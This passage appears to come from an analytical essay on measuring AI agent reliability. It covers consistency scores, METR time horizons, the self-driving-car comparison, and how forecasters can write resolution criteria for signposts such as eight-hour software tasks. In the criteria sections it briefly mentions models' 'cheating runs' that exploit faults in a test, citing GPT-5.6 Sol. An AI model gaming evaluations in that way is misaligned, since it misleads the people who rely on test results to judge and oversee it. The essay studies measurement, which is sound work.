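(2p − 1)²

The researchers average this score over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04, which is what an airline agent would score if it approved the same refund request three times and denied it twice. The split agent described earlier would score 1 overall, and the erratic agent would score 0.

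Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can do a task in more ways. Another possible reason is that the formula gives the highest score for consistent failure, which should raise a weak model's score on tasks it always fails.

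The overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA. Two-ninths of the score had little room to rise because most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures. The lack of progress on outcome consistency is more worrying because models had plenty of room to improve there.

Five runs per task are also few. An agent with even odds of success on every task should score 0 for outcome consistency, but over five runs it would score about 0.2 on average by chance. The researchers used only one harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could produce quite different results. They reduced the randomness in the models' outputs where the settings allowed it, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Their choice of measures and weights is subjective,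 and 26 customer-service tasks can't represent office work in general. These limits make the exact scores uncertain, but they don't fully account for the inconsistency, since Thinkingbox found the same problem with 20 runs on each of 507 tasks.

### How slow reliability gains fit with growing horizons

The Princeton study and METR's trend can both be right because they measure different things. The Princeton measures separate reliability from accuracy, while METR estimates how long a task can be at a fixed success rate. Suppose an older agent succeeds 20% of the time on every task in a test and a newer one succeeds 80% of the time:

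| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 | 0.03% | 33% |

Outcome consistency hasn't changed, yet the newer agent is about a thousand times as likely to succeed five times in a row, a large improvement in reliability for anyone who wants success on nearly every attempt. The robustness measures can also stay the same while success rates rise. If rewording the instructions reduces each agent's successes by a tenth, both have a robustness of 0.9, although the newer agent succeeds on 72% of reworded tasks and the older one on only 18%.

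METR's results for GPT-5 suggest how horizons could lengthen without agents becoming more consistent. Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always passed some tasks, always failed others and sometimes passed the rest. If a successor has the same mixture on tasks twice as long, its horizon has doubled, but it is no more consistent at the limit of its ability. Someone who always gives agents the hardest work they can sometimes do would see little gain in reliability from one model to the next, while someone who gives them the same task every month might see a large gain.

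*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that reliability should be measured separately from capability, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely a firm can use them. The researchers accept that sufficiently capable models would be reliable anyway, but only as accuracy approaches 100%. They expect agents to remain far from that point because benchmarks keep getting harder.

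The reply gives a convincing reason to measure reliability, but it doesn't show that the delay on any particular task will be long. Doing a month's accounts doesn't get harder when researchers publish a new benchmark. If an agent's success rate on those accounts rises to 99%, its outcome consistency must rise to about 0.96. The study's low consistency scores are good evidence that agents released by mid-2026 hadn't reached that success rate on most of the tasks tested. To estimate when they will, a forecaster would need success rates for the same tasks over successive models, sorted by how close each task's rate is to 100%.

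### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the standard example of a long delay. In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University drove from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan that steered itself for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles. They worked the accelerator and brake themselves and took over the steering when necessary. If each mile had an independent 1.8% chance of needing a person to steer, a person would have had to steer during about one ten-mile trip in six.

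Later demonstrations relied less on human help. In 2004, no vehicle finished a desert race organized by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the best one covered about seven miles. The next year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. In 2015, a blind man rode alone on public streets in Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. In February 2026, it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas.

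The first public service therefore came 25 years after the drive across the country, but only five years after the ride in Austin. In the 1995 drive, a person controlled the car's speed and was ready to steer, so it was an early success at a much easier task. The 2015 ride is a fairer starting point for measuring how long an unaided success takes to become routine. The delay from that ride is similar to the longest one in the table for software agents.

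Even in 2026, Waymo's service is dependable only under conditions the company has chosen. It operates in areas Waymo has prepared for, and remote staff provide guidance when a car's software can't determine what to do. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the streets, partly because so many of them sent requests for help at once.

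### Karpathy's march of nines

Engineers describe reliability by counting nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who led Tesla's work on automated driving, drew a general rule from that field, saying that progress is a "march of nines" in which each additional nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. Karpathy recalled a perfect ride in one of Google's self-driving cars around 2014, years before the public could take one, and estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his roughly five years there.

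Karpathy was giving an experienced engineer's impression rather than measurements, but the curves used for time horizons imply something similar. Each extra nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth. With a constant hazard, or on METR's curve with a slope of 1, that requires the horizon to grow about tenfold. If the horizon doubles every four months, each nine takes about 13 months, or about 22 months with the declining hazard typical of AI models. Karpathy's estimate for Tesla works out to between 20 and 30 months per nine.

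Waymo's reports to California's motor vehicle department suggest a slower pace. In 2015, when the project was still part of Google, test drivers took over about once every 1,200 miles, and by 2020 they took over about once every 30,000 miles. The rate improved about 24-fold in five years, or tenfold every three and a half years. This is a rough measure, because companies had some discretion over which takeovers to report and the routes changed.

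The comparison between self-driving cars and software agents holds best for unattended work in which a failure does serious damage. In both cases, developers get common situations working first, then have to find the many rare ones that still cause failures. Each additional nine of reliability also takes longer to prove. American drivers have about one fatal crash per 80 million miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its cars are at least that good. An agent that handles payments or medical records could face a similar burden. Karpathy argues that important software is like driving because one mistake can expose millions of people's private data.

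The comparison with driverless cars doesn't hold where people can catch a failure before it does harm. Companies can sell a coding agent that fails half the time, because a programmer can discard bad code and run the agent again. A car can't retry a turn after hitting a pedestrian, so a taxi company can't sell rides in one that crashes even once in a thousand trips. Revenue from early, unreliable agents also funds better ones, whereas developers of driverless taxis spent years with almost no fares.

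Most office work also needs fewer nines of reliability than driving. The bookkeeping agent could work unchecked at 98.8%, just under two nines. Human drivers have almost eight nines per mile, measured by fatal crashes. If each nine takes the same effort, bookkeeping should take much less time to become dependable than driving, even at the same rate of progress.

Dependable software agents can spread faster than dependable robotaxis. Waymo had to buy vehicles, prepare for each city and get permission to operate, so some of the years between its first public service and its present size had little to do with reliability. An agent that passes a firm's tests can start working for thousands of customers within days, although professional rules and the need to reorganize work will delay some customers.

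Under Karpathy's rule, each nine of reliability takes a fixed amount of work, so if a company doubles the work it does each year, each nine takes less time than the one before. METR's time horizons grew while AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending, so anyone who projects a constant doubling time is also assuming that spending will keep growing or that something else, such as AI's help with research, will take the place of that growth.

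## How to write a signpost that both sides can resolve

A proponent and a skeptic who accept the same loosely worded signpost can disagree by a year or more about when an AI reached it, because dependable performance may come that much later than a first success. They can prevent most of these disputes by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an AI has reached the signpost, before either of them knows the result.

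### The eight-hour signpost

The claim "AI can do software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours" names a kind of work and a length, but published figures give different answers depending on how the parties interpret it. METR publishes horizons with margins of error. Cotra counted how many of METR's tasks longer than eight hours Claude Opus 4.6 solved in six runs each. OpenAI estimated success rates on its own researchers' tasks. The 80% figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a report on a survey of AI forecasts.

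| What "can do" means | Has an AI reached it? |
|---|---|
| METR's best estimate of the 50% horizon is at least 8 hours | Yes, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (11 h 59 min) |
| The lower end of METR's 95% interval is at least 8 hours | Not Opus 4.6 (5 hours), but Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 (8.5 hours) |
| An agent solves most of METR's longer tasks at least once in six runs | Yes, Opus 4.6 (14 of 19 tasks) |
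| An agent solves most of them in all six runs | Not Opus 4.6 (4 of 19 tasks) |
| METR's best estimate of the 80% horizon is at least 8 hours | Not by May 2026 (3 h 6 min for Mythos Preview) |
| Agents succeed on at least half of OpenAI's research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | Not by October 2026 (35%) |

Even the first "yes" was less certain than it looks. METR originally estimated the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying a single task more or less in the suite could have changed the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

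An AI may have reached the 80% version since May. Faisal's report suggests that GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours. In other recent models, the 50% horizon is 4 to 10 times the 80% horizon. If the 40-hour estimate is right and the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours. Only a measured 80% horizon could settle whether an AI has reached that version.

### What the criteria have to fix

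The parties should start by stating the larger claim that the signpost is evidence for. Otherwise, they may agree that an agent passed but disagree about what follows. One may conclude that programmers will lose their jobs, and the other that agents are good at tidy exercises. Each party should also write down how much a pass or a failure would change their forecast, because the test isn't worth running if neither result would change anyone's mind.

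They also have to name the set of tasks. Cotra counts 19 tasks longer than eight hours in METR's January 2026 suite, while Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 of eight hours or more. An agent that solved 16 would have solved 84% of the tasks by Cotra's count and 52% by Metavert's. The kind of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. On OpenAI's less tidy research tasks, agents usually fail at lengths of four to eight hours.

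"Eight hours" needs a definition too. Cotra's example is counting how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse. One reader might need ten hours, but 300 people with a page or so each could finish in about a minute. A proponent could therefore call it a ten-hour task, while a skeptic could call it hundreds of one-minute tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would take. On METR's tasks, which mostly don't divide well, the team's time has been close to the time one person needs.

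The measure and threshold should identify one published or computable number, such as the lower end of METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon. The threshold must also be reachable. Lee reports that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly. A skeptic who insisted on 95% would win however good AI became.

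If the criteria don't specify the number of attempts, a proponent can cite the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, and a skeptic can cite the 4 that it solved every time.

The sample size determines whether either side can blame the result on luck. Suppose the threshold is 95% and an agent gets one attempt at each of 153 tasks. It would score just over 95% with 146 successes, but a somewhat worse agent could easily do that by chance. To show with the usual 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 95%, the agent needs 150 successes. An agent with a true rate of 99% would pass this stricter test 93% of the time, while one with a true rate of 97% would pass only about a third of the time. A proponent should know these odds before agreeing to the test.

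A budget prevents arguments about successes that nobody would pay for. Lee says METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, and at that rate eight hours of human work costs $400. If an agent did the same task for $20,000, a proponent could say that it can do the task, and a skeptic could say that no employer would ever use it. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) allows computing to cost up to five times as much as equivalent human labor, which would be $2,000 for this task.

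Rules about human help and the harness determine what counts as the AI's own work. GPT-6 Astra would have met or missed a signpost of 90% on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness. The criteria should specify who chooses the harness, when that choice becomes final, and whether a person may restart a stuck agent or answer its questions. Otherwise, a skeptic could count a pass as a failure because someone restarted the agent once.

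How the evaluator treats cheating can change whether a model meets the signpost, as GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons show. If the signpost requires the lower end of METR's interval to be at least eight hours, Sol misses it when cheating runs count as failures but meets it when the evaluator discards those runs.

### Who scores, and on what evidence

The parties need a scorer they both trust, particularly if no program can check the work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work and that none met its standard for an employee. An employer is a sensible judge of that standard, but a developer whose model failed could object that another employer would have accepted the work. The parties can deal with this by choosing the employer and writing down its standard before the test.

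People already disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed one of its own thresholds. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company set the threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's investigation then found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

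As Rodriguez summarizes it, the threshold of twice the earlier pace allows several answers. METR's best estimate is roughly at the threshold, but the lower end of its range, 1.3 times, is far below it. METR also attributes only about 80% of the speedup to AI. If only that share counts, AI has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier one, just short of the threshold.

Outsiders can't examine most of the key evidence in this dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Companies have legitimate secrets, but the two sides should agree beforehand on the minimum the scorer must be able to publish. If the scorer can't publish that much, the two sides could leave the signpost unresolved or agree to accept the scorer's word.

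### When the test becomes unusable

A test may stop giving reliable results before any model reaches the signpost that depends on it. METR already considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its January suite, and it warns that it may skip some models. After an update in May 2026, its tracker still had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If such a model were the first to reach a signpost, a skeptic could treat the missing figure as a failure.

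Changes to a test cause similar trouble. When METR enlarged its task suite in January, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from about 4 hours 48 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, although the model hadn't changed. A five-hour signpost would have switched from missed to met. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that METR also removed flawed tasks and that its estimates of the pace of progress rose a lot.

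A measure can also stop making sense when people change how they work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes this problem in its studies of how much AI speeds up programmers. Many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes.

The criteria should specify the version of the test, whether later corrections count, and either a successor test or a person who will choose one. If nobody runs an adequate test by the deadline, the result should be "unresolved" rather than "no".

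### A complete set of criteria

The eight-hour signpost might read as follows. The numbers are only examples, but each row prevents one of the disputes described above.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Agents can do a day's self-contained software work without help. A pass is not by itself evidence about jobs. |
| Tasks | An independent organizer draws 153 unpublished tasks at random from a larger set. Two skilled people new to each task take 7 to 10 hours on average, and a team could not finish it much faster. |
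| Measure and threshold | First success: at least 5 tasks solved. Dependable success: at least 150 tasks solved. |
| Attempts | First success: up to ten per task. Dependable success: one per task. |
| Budget | First success: no limit, but the developer publishes the total. Dependable success: $400 per task. |
| Help and harness | The developer submits one publicly available harness before the draw. Nobody helps the agent after it starts. |
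| Scorer | The organizer runs hidden tests and publishes every result. A named referee, chosen by both parties, settles disputes. |
| Cheating | A run that exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method counts as a failure. |
| Sample size | The organizer draws all 153 tasks at once and may not stop early or add more. |
| Unusable test | Either side may challenge a task before seeing results, and the organizer replaces faulty ones. If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the signpost is unresolved. |

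First success requires five tasks because a single task could be much easier than its timing suggests. Neither side may challenge a task after the results are known, because a skeptic could then find faults only in the tasks the agent solved, and a proponent only in the tasks it didn't.

### How forecasters word such questions

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and the public between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It asked when an AI would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by METR. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

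The question specifies the task length, the success rate and the source of the measurement, which removes most of the ambiguity in the eight-hour example. Using METR's benchmark also means using METR's tasks, scoring and rule on cheating. But the answer depends on METR continuing to publish suitable figures.

The forecasts look slow compared with METR's trend. An 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would need to double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours. That would take five or six months if the horizon doubled every four months, or about nine months at the slower pace since 2019, so an AI would reach the threshold between late 2026 and early 2027. Many participants probably answered before METR published the Mythos Preview result on May 8, and some may have expected progress to slow.

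Survey respondents also forecast the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Within three weeks, Mythos Preview had passed the public's median and come close to the other two. Naam puts the same model's horizon at four hours, so a bet that the horizon would reach 3.5 hours would have won on his figure but lost on the institute's. Even a signpost tied to METR should specify which published number decides it.

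The institute couldn't use an existing benchmark for AGI, so it described a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, within the cost limit described earlier. The question resolves when more than half of the survey's panelists agree that such a system exists. A footnote in the same article describes the standard as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A system better than nine professionals in ten, but worse than the best, would meet the main definition and fail the one in the footnote. Parties who summarize their criteria should say which text is binding.

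A panel can judge work that no program can score, but predicting what a panel will believe is not quite the same as predicting what will be true. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced this series of surveys, criticized how it had framed a question of this kind. The institute revised both the report and the announcement.

Some forecasters avoid success rates. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so valuable that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Cotra would count AI research as fully automated if firing all human technical staff would slow progress by only 25%.

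Both definitions include the effort of checking, retrying and repairing failed work, which a success rate leaves out. But no company is likely to run the experiment. OpenAI has asked its researchers a milder version of the question, and the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The answer is hypothetical, and the respondents wouldn't necessarily lose their own jobs, but an outside firm could repeat the question every year and publish the trend.

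### Shifting the standard after the event

One way to shift a test is to ask for reliability only after a demonstration has succeeded. Suppose a doubter says that no agent will ever close a company's books. An agent then produces five correct sets in ten attempts, and the doubter replies that half isn't good enough. The doubter should record that the agent reached the original signpost and propose a new one for reliability.

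A proponent can do the opposite and count one success as passing a test of dependable performance. Suppose the proponent had predicted that small companies would be leaving their books to agents by the end of 2027. A video of one agent closing one set of books doesn't meet that standard, and neither do five correct sets out of ten. The proponent may still cite them as progress, but the prediction isn't met until small companies are leaving their books to agents.

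People can make either move without noticing, because each side tends to remember its own meaning of "can". An observer can check for a shift by asking what each person would have said if the result had been the opposite. If the doubter would have taken ten failures in a row as proof that agents can't do bookkeeping, then five successes have to count against the doubter's view.

People should still be free to change their minds. On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March 5, after the Opus 4.6 result, she had written that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". She didn't claim to have meant something else, and because she had named the test, the success rate and the date, readers could see how far off she thought she was.

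### Recording two dates

The parties can remove much of the temptation to switch standards by recording two dates for every signpost. The first is the date an AI first succeeds, recorded with the number of attempts, the cost and any help it had. The second is the date an AI first passes the test of dependable success, and it stays blank until then. The two dates may come from different AI systems.

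For the eight-hour signpost, the date of first success is no later than February 2026, when Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the longer tasks at least once. The date for dependable performance was still blank in May, since even the 80% horizon was far below eight hours. Proponents can cite the first date and skeptics the missing second one without disputing each other's evidence.

The gap between the dates is also worth forecasting. Counting from February 2026, the median forecasts imply a gap between 50% and 80% success on eight-hour tasks of about two years for superforecasters, four for experts and 11 for the public. The formula in the previous section gives about a year at the recent pace of progress. If METR measures an 80% horizon of eight hours by early 2027, that would favor the one-year estimate, at least for tidy software tasks. If there is still no such result in 2029 despite regular testing,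 the skeptics will have been right about a long delay.

The two dates can also be almost the same. That may turn out to be the case for AISI's Zero Energy network, which GPT-5.6 Sol never solved and GPT-6 Astra solved in all 11 completed runs. Those runs show only that the success rate is at least 76%, so AISI would need more runs to establish dependable success.

Both dates should be the dates of the runs. METR says there can be a significant gap between starting a measurement and publishing it. If one were a run date and the other a publication date, the delay between them would partly reflect how quickly evaluators write up their results.

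### Objections to the proposal

The second date costs much more to establish than the first. Timing two people on each of 153 eight-hour tasks would cost about $122,000 at METR's minimum rate, and the agent's runs could add $61,000. Academics once considered $100,000 shocking for a whole benchmark, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. For 160-hour tasks, timing the people alone would cost about $2.4 million, and Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to spend weeks on each task.

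The parties can reduce the expense of eight-hour tasks. An organizer could first try an agent on ten tasks with estimated lengths and stop if it failed two or more, which would screen out 62% of agents with a true success rate of 80% but fewer than 1% of those with a rate of 99%. The organizer would pay for human timing only when an agent looked likely to pass, and could reuse the times for later agents if the tasks stayed secret. The cost is also modest for an AI company. At October's daily rate, OpenAI's median researcher would use $122,000 worth of agents in about 51 days. For month-long tasks, the objection is much stronger, and the second date may have to come from records of real work.

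Developers may also train their models for the test once they know it matters. Keeping the tasks private helps, and METR uses only model providers that agree not to retain data from its private tasks. But a developer could still submit many versions of a model. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 95% has about a 5% chance of passing the 153-task test by luck, but if ten such agents try, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. Requiring a second pass on fresh tasks cuts that chance to about 2%. An agent with a 99% success rate would still pass both tests 87% of the time, though timing humans on the tasks would cost twice as much.

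The thresholds remain arbitrary, since nothing important changes when an agent improves from 94.9% to 95%. An arbitrary threshold can still settle a bet if both sides accepted it beforehand, and they can make it less arbitrary by deriving it from the claim. For example, they could use the success rate at which an employer could stop checking the work. If the organizer publishes every run, readers who prefer 80% or 99% can see how the agent did by their own standard, although 153 tasks are too few to show a 99% success rate.

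Thresholds are harder to set for work that depends on judgment. METR's staff found none of the tests that models had designed useful, but in a closer case two competent judges might disagree. The criteria should name several judges, require that they not be told whether a person or an AI did the work, and set the number who must approve it. The organizer should publish the vote count as well as the verdict, since three votes to two is much weaker evidence than five to nothing.
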